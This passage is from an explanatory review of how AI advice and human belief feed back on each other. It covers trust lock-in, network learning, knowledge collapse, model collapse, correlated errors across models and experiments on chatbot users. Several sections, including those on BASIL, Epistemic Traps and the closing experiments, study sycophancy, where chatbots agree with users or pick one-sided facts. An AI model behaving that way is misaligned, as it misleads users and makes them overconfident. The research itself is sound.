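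With 100 users, the threshold is at λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.1. If both are 0.11, the product is 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21, and the precision that users claim eventually grows by 10% per round (√1.21 = 1.1). New measurements add only a fixed amount of precision per round, so their share of the total shrinks. The earliest measurements keep the most weight because they have gone through the feedback loop the most times.

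The table below applies these equations to 100 users and an AI that makes no measurements of its own. It gives precision as a multiple of the precision of one measurement.

| Mutual trust | (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ | Weight of the first ten rounds after 100 rounds | The same after 1,000 rounds | Precision each user claims after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | 11% | 1% | 480 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 19% | 2% | 2,550 |
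| 0.11 | 1.21 | 61% | 61% | 756,000 |

In those 100 rounds, the users have made only 10,000 measurements between them.

The theorem shows that beliefs above the threshold end up false, but not how large the error is. At 0.11, the typical error is only about 2% of that of a single measurement. Someone working alone would need about 2,100 measurements to get as close. Even when everyone takes everyone at face value, the error is at most about a tenth of a single measurement's, because the AI has averaged a hundred people's first readings. The loop does more damage to people's sense of how much they know than to their beliefs. After 100 rounds at 0.11, the typical error is about 19 times as large as users think.

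This mild result depends on independent noise. If everyone's early measurements share a mistake, perhaps because they all rely on the same flawed study, averaging does not remove it. Suppose the first ten rounds are off by the same amount and every later round is free of this error. At a trust of 0.09, the error fades to 1% of its original size after 1,000 rounds, but at 0.11, 61% of it remains permanently. Correcting it also gets harder with time. Evidence that reaches everyone in round 11 has to be worth about 30 ordinary measurements to count as much as everything else combined, and in round 101 it has to be worth about 150,000.

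### What could break the loop

Nobody in the model discounts the echo. If the developer could estimate the AI's influence on its users and subtract some of it before training, the correction would not have to be perfectly accurate. At a trust of 0.11, removing a little over 17% of the echo brings the product below 1. At full mutual trust, however, the product is 100, and the developer would have to remove 99% of the echo.

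The model also holds trust constant as the group grows, which is why a trust of 0.11 is enough for lock-in. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each voice less weight in a larger group. They note that a poll of five million people may sway a reader less than a talk with five friends. If the AI's total weight on all its users stays at 1, the product is λ₂ for any number of users, and lock-in then requires people to trust the AI's stated precision more than their own.

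Trust could also fall later. Qiu and colleagues extend the theorem to trust that differs between users and changes slowly, provided the combined product stays above 1. Suppose trust is 0.11 for 100 rounds and then drops to 0.09. The old belief loses half its weight within about 65 rounds, because users' private beliefs were sound all along. So although Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible, in their model it lasts only while trust stays high enough. Real people would probably recover more slowly, since few can separate what they saw from what they were told.

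Finally, no unusually strong evidence arrives from outside. Qiu and colleagues say that fact-checking and AI abilities that do not come from human data might counteract the loop, but they leave open how strong these effects are.

### A hundred simulated agents

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, play both 100 people with opinions taken from Reddit and an authority whom these people consulted. The authority saw the group's opinions and gave each person a view based on them. Each person then restated their own opinion in under ten words. A larger model placed every statement on a scale from 0 to 1.

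The four topics were whether public discourse has become stupider since 2016, whether population decline is good for future generations, whether the *Citizens United* ruling on campaign spending was the worst thing to happen to American politics, and whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. On all four, opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg question, opinions started in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost all were close to 0.9. The pattern held across eight runs.

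This is good evidence that such a loop can produce agreement, but weak evidence that it produces error, because the topics are largely matters of judgement and no new facts arrive during a run. The set-up also favoured the result. The prompts described the authority as having expertise and required the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance, which may explain why they ended near the extremes. One AI model played every part, so its leanings may have determined where opinion settled. In one published exchange, a simulated person thinks Ginsburg lost her legacy through pride, and the authority replies that her decision reflected resilience and dedication. A run with the same starting opinions but no authority to consult would help to separate the effect of the loop from that of the model's leanings.

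### Opinions that mix through a network

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI to a population of people who also talk to one another. They follow the DeGroot rule, under which everyone repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they hear. This rule is simpler than Bayes' rule and does not track how confident people are. Each person gets one noisy signal at the start and no evidence afterwards, so the best the population can do is agree on the plain average of all the signals. The *learning gap* is the distance between that average and the opinion they eventually share.

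The AI's output, a, and each person's opinion, pᵢ, change as follows:

a(t+1) = ρ × a(t) + (1 − ρ) × (weighted average of current opinions)

pᵢ(t+1) = (1 − βᵢ) × (weighted average of what person i hears) + βᵢ × a(t)

The weights in the first line are the AI's training weights, and βᵢ is how much person i relies on the AI. A high ρ means the AI updates slowly.

Suppose a population's majority group is twice the size of its minority, and people are four times as likely to be linked to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. If the majority's signals average 1 and the minority's average 0, the right answer is 0.667. Without an AI, everyone ends up at 0.75, because members of the majority have more links and so more influence.

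When an AI is added with ρ and every β at 0.5, the result depends on the majority's share of the training weight. If that share is two thirds, in line with the majority's size, the shared opinion is 0.692 and the learning gap shrinks from 0.083 to 0.026. If it is 80%, perhaps because the majority writes more online, the shared opinion is 0.785 and the gap is larger than with no AI. In this network, the AI helps as long as the share is between about 51% and 75%.

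To pick a good training weight, a developer would also need to know how much each group relies on the AI. In the next table, the majority's training weight stays at two thirds, but one group relies on the AI heavily (β = 0.9) and the other hardly at all (β = 0.1).

| | Majority relies on the AI | Minority relies on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fast updating (ρ = 0.1) | 0.646 | 0.766 |
| Slow updating (ρ = 0.9) | 0.661 | 0.704 |

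With fast updating, the AI does harm when the minority relies on it. Members of the minority then adopt an output that mostly reflects majority opinion, while the majority learns little about the minority's views. With slow updating, the same training weight helps whether the minority or the majority relies on the AI.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this for more segregated populations. When ρ is above a threshold, a range of training weights improves on having no AI for every level of segregation they consider and every pattern of reliance. Below the threshold, practically no weight does. This standard is strict, so an AI that fails it could still help most real populations.

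Slow updating works here because the AI's first output averages the original signals before conversation distorts them, and an AI that updates slowly stays close to that output. This helps only because all the evidence arrives at the start. In Qiu and colleagues' model, evidence keeps arriving, and the problem is that the earliest evidence has a lasting influence. Slower retraining is therefore not a general remedy for feedback loops.

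Giving the minority extra weight does not always help either. Acemoglu and colleagues find that if people rely only lightly on the AI, this extra weight improves learning when segregation is moderate but worsens it when segregation is low or high. Giving the majority too much weight (over 80% when it is twice the size of the minority) always worsens learning, and the harm grows as segregation rises.

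Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global AI with several local ones. Suppose there are two topics, and each group has first-hand information about only one of them. Each topic has a local AI that learns only from the informed group, which also relies on it more than the other group does. They prove that local AIs improve learning on both topics, and that replacing them with a single global AI worsens learning on at least one.

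In the same example network, local AIs cut the gap from 0.25 to 0.09 on the majority's topic and from 0.75 to 0.28 on the minority's. These figures assume that ρ is 0.5 and that reliance is 0.5 in the informed group and 0.25 in the other. With a global AI, the two gaps always add up to 1, so narrowing one widens the other by the same amount. This tradeoff is partly built into the model, which requires the global AI to give each group the same weight on every topic. A single AI that learned which sources to trust on each subject would behave like a set of local ones.

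### When people stop finding things out

In the models described so far, people either keep collecting evidence or have all collected some already, whatever the AI does. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) ask what happens when good advice makes people less willing to learn for themselves.

In this model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of one's own case, such as a patient's symptoms. When people make an effort to learn about their own cases, they also add a little to the general knowledge everyone shares, but they ignore this benefit to others. The AI gives advice only about individual cases. The more accurate its advice is, the less effort people put into learning about their own cases, and the less general knowledge they produce. General knowledge also goes out of date as the world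 changes.

If X is the precision of general knowledge, it changes from one period to the next by

X(t+1) = 1 / [Σ² + 1 / (X(t) + new knowledge from effort)]

where Σ² measures how much the world changes. Effort depends on X in turn, because knowledge of one's own case is useless in this model without general knowledge. When X is small, keeping it steady takes effort proportional to X². The effort people choose is proportional to X^(ε/2), where ε is the elasticity of effort, meaning the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%.

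This puts the dividing line at ε = 4. If general knowledge is already scarce and then halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter. If ε is 2, actual effort falls only to a half, so knowledge recovers. If ε is 6, actual effort falls to an eighth, so knowledge keeps shrinking.

When ε is below 4, a more accurate AI lowers the long-run level of general knowledge, but never to zero. When ε is above 4, a population can sustain its general knowledge only if it starts with enough. Otherwise, the level falls towards zero. The more accurate the AI, the more knowledge the population needs at the start. Past a certain accuracy, general knowledge collapses whatever its starting level, and people get excellent advice about their own cases but can't use it.

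A more accurate AI makes people better off up to a point and worse off beyond it. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider deliberately making the AI's advice less accurate. They also find that pooling knowledge across a larger community always helps and raises the level of AI accuracy at which collapse occurs. But for large communities, this threshold grows only with the logarithm of the community's size, so the community sharing knowledge has to grow exponentially to keep pace with steady gains in AI accuracy. Their formulas also imply that in large communities where collapse is possible, the best level of accuracy is more than 80% of the threshold, which would leave a regulator aiming for it little room for error.

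People in this model update correctly and know how little they know, so a collapse leaves them ignorant but not confidently wrong. The result also depends on the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. In an extension where AI produces some itself, people keep at least that much even in the worst outcome, and a drop in human effort matters less the more research AI does. The mechanism seems most relevant to knowledge that comes from people's own experience, such as how a new software bug behaves. Acemoglu and colleagues cite the fall in activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, after people began asking AI instead.

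### Copies of copies

When developers train AI models on text from earlier models, the newer ones lose information, starting with the rarest. Researchers call this *model collapse*. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured it with very simple language models trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. After twelve generations of training only on the previous generation's output, the training text contained 20% of the original rare words. Mixing in fresh human text each time stopped the decline. The share of rare words levelled off at 49% when a tenth of the training text was fresh, and at 86% when half was. Keeping all the earlier text preserved every rare word.

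Le describes the process with one equation. If q is the share of facts that a model gets right, then in the next generation

q(t+1) = φ + (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − u) × q(t)

where φ is the share that fresh text supplies, σ is the chance that copying preserves a fact, and u is the chance that the fact has changed in the meantime. Suppose φ is 20% and σ is 90%. In a world that never changes, q settles at 71%. If a tenth of all facts change each generation, it settles at 57%. But the model still has an answer for 71% of the facts, and a fifth of those answers are out of date. Nothing in the answer itself tells a user whether it belongs to that fifth.

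Le tested models on 2,000 invented facts that changed at a set rate. As the rate increased, accuracy fell and outdated answers rose. Models that built on the previous generation's weights (the numbers that store what a network has learned) kept more facts when nothing changed, but gave more outdated answers when facts did change.

Filtering the training text can make the loss worse. When Le kept only the samples rated most plausible by a reference model, coverage of rare words fell to 2%, compared with 20% for a random selection of the same size. A developer who removes odd-looking text may therefore also remove rare facts.

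These experiments treat the supply of fresh text as given, although people who can ask an AI have less reason to write it. In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) model the choice between using AI and working by hand as a game between pairs of people who share the value of their joint work. Using AI takes less effort, but the quality of its output falls as more people use it. In one of their examples, human work has a value of 4.5 and takes 2 units of effort, while AI work takes 1.5 units and loses 0.2 in value for every 10% of the population that uses AI.

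People take up AI as long as they personally benefit. A partner bears half of any loss in quality, so people keep switching to AI until its work is worth 1 less than human work, twice the 0.5 it saves in effort. At that point, half the population uses AI and the average payoff has dropped from 2.5 to 2.25. The same reasoning explains why, as Baumann and colleagues prove, everyone does worse on average whenever human and AI work coexist on a task that people would have done without AI. On tasks that nobody would have done without AI, it either helps or makes no difference. The model assumes that heavier use lowers quality, but Le's results suggest that enough fresh or archived human text could prevent that decline.

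### Checking the AI, and having more than one

In 1988, the anthropologist Alan Rogers modelled a similar problem without AI. In his model, people can either find out for themselves what works, which takes effort, or copy someone else. Copying spreads because it is easier, but the more people copy, the more often they copy outdated behaviour. It stops spreading when both strategies work equally well. At that point, the population is no better off than if nobody had ever copied, a result known as *Rogers' paradox*.

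Suppose that being right is worth 1 and that finding out the truth for oneself subtracts 0.2. Someone who finds out gets 0.8, so people copy until copying is right 80% of the time. To keep copying that accurate, about 21% of people must keep finding things out for themselves if the world changes in 5% of periods, and about 44% must if it changes in 10%.

The paradox carries over to people who consult an AI that learns from them. Le, Collins and colleagues (2026) simulated such a population and found that AI left the paradox intact unless people could override it by working out the answer themselves when the AI's answer failed. In the example above, someone who asks the AI first, checks its answer and works out their own only if the AI is wrong gets 0.96 minus the cost of checking. That is better than 0.8 as long as the cost is below 0.16. Checking also corrects what the AI learns next, so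 it helps people who never check.

This remedy works only if people can see the AI's mistakes. A programmer soon notices if suggested code doesn't run, but someone who accepts a wrong answer about the long-term effects of a diet may never get a clear sign that it was wrong, and so has no reason to override the AI.

Another possible remedy is to use several different AIs. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed body of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. They pooled what the copies wrote, divided it among them again for the next round of training, and repeated this for ten rounds. They measured how well the models predicted genuine text.

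A single model did best at first, because it had all the data, but then deteriorated quickly. Averaged over ten rounds, four models did best, or sixteen when the models were larger and there was more data. The advantage of using several models shrank but did not disappear when Hodel and West replaced a tenth of the artificial text with real text in each round. They suggest that each model's output contains something new for the others, whereas a single model sees only its own output. The experiment shows that diversity helps preserve information the models began with, but it cannot show that diversity would correct a mistake they all shared from the start.

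Separate AIs would also weaken the loop in Qiu and colleagues' model. If 100 users with a mutual trust of 0.11 split evenly between ten AIs that do not learn from one another, the product for each group is only 0.12, far below the threshold. At a trust of 0.5, the product for a group of ten is 2.5, which is still above the threshold, and no group could safely have more than four users. The benefit would also disappear if the AIs trained on one another's output, because that would rejoin the separate loops.

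### Confident error and lost knowledge

These mechanisms differ in what they do to people's beliefs, and so in what would prevent the harm.

| Mechanism | Long-run result | Do people know something is wrong? | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users and AI repeat each other's beliefs | Growing confidence in a slightly wrong value | No | Discounting the echo, lower trust, separate AIs |
| A fast-updating AI joins a divided network | Agreement on a badly weighted average | The model does not include confidence | Sound training weights, with slow updating or local AIs |
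| AI advice replaces effort to learn | Loss of general knowledge | Yes | Wider sharing of knowledge, less accurate advice |
| Models train on copies in a fixed world | Loss of rare knowledge | Only if they look for it | Fresh or archived human text, several models |
| Models train on copies in a changing world | Outdated answers | Only if they check | Fresh human text, checking |

Only the first model produces confident error through the loop alone, and that error is small when the measurements are independent. None of these models gives the AI a fixed slant of its own, though a shared interpretive frame could amount to one. Adding such a slant to Qiu and colleagues' equations changes the result considerably.

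Suppose the AI reports the average of its users' beliefs plus a small constant, b. Users move towards the report, the AI averages their new beliefs, and it adds b again. Writing g for (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, the users' lasting error below the threshold is

b × g / (1 − g)

With 100 users and a mutual trust of 0.05, g is 0.25 and the error is a third of b. At a trust of 0.09, where the original theorem guarantees convergence to the truth, g is 0.81 and the error is 4.3 times b. The users keep making sound measurements and become more certain, but their beliefs stay wrong by the same amount. Above the threshold, the error grows without limit.

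A shared slant can therefore keep a population in error even when trust is too low for the loop to do so alone, and the loop can make the error several times larger than the slant. More AIs would help only if they did not share the slant. A user who kept a separate record of their own measurements could discover the problem, because the gap between the average of those measurements and the AI's report would never close.

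## Tests of how AI models update and err

A shared slant does the most harm if the AI keeps it regardless of the evidence and other AIs have it too. Researchers have tested for both by tracking how AI models revise their answers and comparing the mistakes of different models.

### Predictable changes of mind

As in Doob's proof, on average, a Bayesian learner expects to be as confident tomorrow as today. In the signal example, a reader who is 60% sure of a claim has a 52% chance of seeing a positive signal next, which would raise their confidence to 69%, and a 48% chance of seeing a negative one, which would lower it to 50%. Weighted by those chances, the average is still 60%. Across many questions, a good reasoner's present confidence should therefore not predict which way that confidence will move.

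He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test for language models by fitting the equation

change in belief = M × present belief + constant

Six models reasoned in writing about forecasting questions, opinions from the Reddit forum that Freeborn and colleagues studied, and whether a conference should accept a paper. A separate model rated the belief expressed at each step of the reasoning from 0 to 1. A positive M means that a model's expressed belief tends to move further towards the answer it already favours.

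When the models reasoned alone, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for conference papers and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. When M is 0.1, a model's estimates for two questions that start 40 points apart are 44 points apart after one step, and would be 64 points apart after five. Telling the models to think critically barely changed M, which averaged 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no instruction. When two copies of a model debated, the effect disappeared for forecasts but not for conference papers.

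A positive score is not always a fault, because a model whose first answers are too cautious should become more confident as it thinks. If that explained the positive scores, we would expect higher scores to go with better forecasts, but He and colleagues found that they went with worse ones. Random errors in the ratings would tend to lower M, because a rating that is too high by chance is usually followed by a lower one.

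The study covers only the internal reasoning of older models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, with no new evidence from outside. Two papers from 2026 cover models that do receive new evidence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* concludes that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs during a conversation. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* found that as repeated games went on, models' belief changes became smaller and matched Bayesian ones less closely. An advisor with this weakness could stick to an early answer in a long conversation even after the evidence had turned against it.

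### Sycophancy and Bayes' rule

An AI that moves towards the user's opinion may be flattering the user or learning from them. Suppose a model gives a claim a 70% probability, and a user who is right two times in three says it is false. By Bayes' rule, the model should lower its probability to 54%. A drop to 30% would make sense only if the user were right about 84% of the time.

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) introduces two measures that draw this distinction. One is how far a model shifts towards the user after allowing for a rational response, and the other is how far sycophancy makes the model deviate from Bayesian updating. These measures are closer to what π represents in the chatbot models than a count of how often a model abandons a correct answer. Atwell and colleagues also found that fine-tuning models to update in a more Bayesian way significantly reduced sycophancy.

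Neither measure requires knowing the right answer, so researchers can use both on disputed questions. But this also means a model could do well on both while misreading the evidence. For example, an advisor with the 79% frame follows Bayes' rule perfectly.

### Why training might produce a sycophant

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue that sycophancy survives this training because the AI is a misspecified learner. In their model, the learner either agrees with the user or honestly corrects them, then sees whether the user approves. It assumes that agreement wins approval with some probability θ and honesty with probability 1 − θ, so it cannot represent users who like both.

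Suppose users approve of 60% of agreeable answers and 80% of honest ones. A learner that always agrees gets 60% approval, infers that honesty would get only 40%, and keeps agreeing. One that is always honest gets 80% approval and stays honest. Always agreeing and always being honest are both Berk–Nash equilibria. If the learner mixes the two, the evidence favours agreement once more than 75% of its answers are agreeable. If users instead approve of each kind of answer less than half the time, the learner switches back and forth between them. Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only lasting outcome when users approve of honest answers more than half the time and of agreeable ones less than half the time. A learner with a correct model would become honest whenever honest answers got more approval than agreeable ones.

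These proofs assume a learner with two actions and one parameter. They apply to chatbots only by analogy, and the analogy may not hold because reinforcement learning typically compares the ratings that different answers actually receive. A model that sometimes tried honesty in this example could therefore discover that it scores better. Xu and colleagues report that experiments on six models, including GPT-5 Nano, match their predictions, but a different mechanism could produce the same behaviour. Another of their theorems supports a simpler explanation for sycophancy. If raters prefer agreement, even a learner with a correct model will learn to agree.

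### Learning from an ideal reasoner's guesses

Linlu Qiu and others developed a method called Bayesian teaching, in which a language model learns to imitate an ideal Bayesian reasoner, including the reasoner's wrong guesses. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines what models learn from this method. In each of the task's five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights to a user, then sees which one the user wanted. The user has fixed but hidden preferences about price, duration, departure time and stops.

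The untrained model matched the ideal reasoner's recommendation about a third of the time, which is no better than chance. A model trained on the users' true choices matched it 69% of the time, and one trained on the ideal reasoner's recommendations matched it 84% of the time. The ideal reasoner's guesses teach better than the correct answers because the evidence in the early rounds often doesn't settle what the user wants. A model can't reliably infer the correct answer from that evidence, but the ideal reasoner's guess shows what the evidence supports.

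The training also changed the model's internal activity. Tsvilodub and colleagues read estimates of the user's preferences from this activity, and these were closer to the ideal reasoner's estimates than those from the model trained on true choices. When they transplanted the closer estimates into the model trained on true choices, its recommendations improved, though not to the first model's level.

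The tests covered only small models from 2024, mainly Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The method also needs a teacher with the right hypotheses and likelihoods. Such a teacher is easy to build for invented travellers, but much harder for a question like whether a drug is safe. A teacher with the wrong hypotheses or likelihoods would presumably pass those errors on to the model.

### Five advisors

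A user who doubts one AI can ask several. If five AIs each answer true-or-false questions correctly 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single AI.

*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) models the cases in between. In its model, all advisors have the same chance of being right on a given question, but that chance varies from question to question, so their errors have a correlation of ρ. The table applies the model to five advisors and a user who starts at even odds. The last column uses a standard formula, k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ], for the number of independent votes that k correlated votes are worth.

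| Error correlation ρ | Majority is right | Odds for an answer all five give | Equivalent independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 69 to 1 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 76% | 11 to 1 | 2.8 |
| 0.4 | 73% | 5.5 to 1 | 1.9 |
| 0.6 | 71% | 3.7 to 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 70% | 2.3 to 1 | 1 |

Correlation among advisors distorts a user's confidence more than it lowers the majority's accuracy. At a correlation of 0.4, a user who treats five matching answers as independent puts the odds that they are right at 69 to 1, when the odds should be 5.5 to 1. This is the same mistake as counting a repeated opinion as new evidence, but it can happen even if the advisors have never heard one another.

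### How far real models share their errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. These models are now old, and random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong answers seem plausible to almost everyone.

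Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, accounted for some questions being harder than others. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their majority was right 72% of the time, hardly more often than the best single model. Independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When they were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time. Answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people, so some of the errors may be reasonable minority readings. Still, the same calculation for human annotators gives between 4.0 and 5.8 votes across three sets of questions, so people's errors also overlap, but less.

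Newer models also tend to make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes. Models from different companies were no more independent than models from the same company. When the test also included three Gemini models, the average correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models.

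Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, whereas the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3%. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have got those 17 right. The estimate is rough because it rests on so few problems, and a few mistakes in the answer key would change it noticeably.

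The correlation found between AI models' errors depends heavily on the measure and the task. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. By contrast, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's deviations across 62 tasks, while a group of other models had correlations of about 0.90 with one another. Some pairs of AIs may therefore give reasonably independent opinions on some kinds of question, but a user would need measurements to know which pairs and which questions.

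### Choosing a second opinion

An obvious precaution is to consult a model from a different company or family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this on 15 models with downloadable weights, reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36). But both models accepted the same false claim almost as often, 8.9% of the time in pairs from different families and 9.8% in pairs from the same family. A second way of reading the verdicts gave a small difference in the opposite direction.

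The reason is that shared mistakes depend on accuracy as well as correlation. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, both accept the same one at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is 0.36. Both models then accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this rate to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering each model's own rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. A more accurate second model can therefore be a better check than one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's.

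Hossain and colleagues found a similar tension between variety and accuracy. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, up from 1.9, because weak and strong models made different mistakes. The accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90% to 91.5%, but the three strongest companies' models in the test reached 93.3% without the extra variety.

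Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect shared errors without knowing the right answers. A model that says 61 is larger than 72 and, when asked separately, says it is smaller must be wrong about one of them. If two models do this on the same pair of claims, they share an error. In the models' written answers, this check detected between 30% and 78% of shared errors. It misses errors when models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it would not detect a coherent but mistaken interpretive frame.

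### Similar answers to open questions

Models also resemble one another on questions that have no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They used a tool to score how similar pairs of responses were in meaning. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and some models produced the same phrases. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

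In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated part of this with 15 newer models, and about 80% of responses again included the river. But they also found that two responses to the same prompt can score as highly similar while expressing different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, which Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Neither study compares the models with people answering the same prompts, and many people might well have chosen the river too.

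This similarity isn't evidence of shared error, because a metaphor can't be false. It would matter more if models were as uniform in the explanations they consider for a piece of evidence, because a user who consulted several models would then never hear the alternatives. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied, so users may be able to get some of those alternatives by asking for them.

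## Experiments on people who consult AI

The models of chatbots and shared AIs assume that people treat what an AI tells them as evidence. Experiments can test this, but most last only a few minutes, so they measure single changes in belief. We have to infer whether such changes would add up to a stable error.

### A number game with a chatbot

Batista and Griffiths predicted that a chatbot which draws its examples from the user's own hypothesis will make the user more confident but no better informed. To test this, they gave 557 people a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle, in which players see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Here the rule was that all three numbers are even, but a natural first guess is "even numbers that go up by two". Players guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right, then did both again after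 each of two further examples from GPT-5.1-Chat. The typical player finished in under six minutes.

The groups differed in how the chatbot chose its examples:

| Examples from the chatbot | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Fit the rule but broke the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Fit both the rule and the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
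| Default chatbot, no instructions on examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to praise the player's thinking, and 11.8% found the rule.

The large gap between random examples and the default chatbot is statistically solid, although Batista and Griffiths had not planned that comparison. Some of the planned comparisons were weaker. Players whose chatbot confirmed their guesses found the rule less often than players whose chatbot contradicted them, but the difference was not significant. Players with the default chatbot also did worse than those with the contradicting one, but that difference was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043).

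The default and confirming chatbots did not differ significantly in discovery or confidence. Batista and Griffiths conclude that an ordinary chatbot behaves much like one instructed to confirm. However, their equivalence test ruled out only differences in discovery of more than about 12 percentage points, which is twice the default group's discovery rate.

The random group also had a higher drop-out rate, with 16.1% of players leaving without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. If most of those who left were confused, the random group's results look better than they should. But even if we count all of them as failures, the group's discovery rate falls only to about 25%, still four times the default group's.

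Random examples probably worked so well because almost all of them contradict a narrow guess. Among even numbers up to 20, only about one random triple in a hundred goes up by two. A chatbot that tries to contradict the player may choose examples that rule out too little. The paper's example of a contradicting sequence, 2-8-14, rules out "goes up by two" but not "goes up in equal steps".

Most players in the random group still missed the rule, so they mainly gained doubt. Players with the default chatbot stayed wrong and became slightly surer, even though its examples fitted the true rule. Their error would last only while the chatbot supplied all their examples. A single example from elsewhere would usually refute it, which is true of few beliefs about politics or health.

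### Agreeable chatbots and certainty

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four AI models. Brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. The chatbots' one-sided choice of facts caused this change, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable. This matches the model in which a factual bot misleads people by choosing which facts to report. People also thought the agreeable chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, so they had little reason to discount the flattery.

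Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied AI advice on personal conflicts. In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. Those who read the supportive reply rated themselves 62% and 43% more "in the right" in the two experiments, and were less willing to apologise or make amends. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds of live chat, and those who used the agreeable chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right. Telling people that a reply came from an AI instead of a person made no significant difference.

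Nobody knows who was right in the real conflicts. But participants were assigned to chatbots at random, so the two groups should have had equally good cases on average, and the gap in their verdicts must come from the chatbots. It's harder to say which chatbot caused it. In the imagined disputes, one chatbot flattered people and the other criticized them, so some of the gap may come from the criticism making people less sure of themselves.

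*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Participants either had no AI or talked every other day about matters such as relationships and careers with an agreeable chatbot, a challenging one, or a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. Users of the agreeable chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one. Certainty stayed level or fell slightly over the three weeks, and the agreeable chatbot had no measurable effect on intellectual humility.

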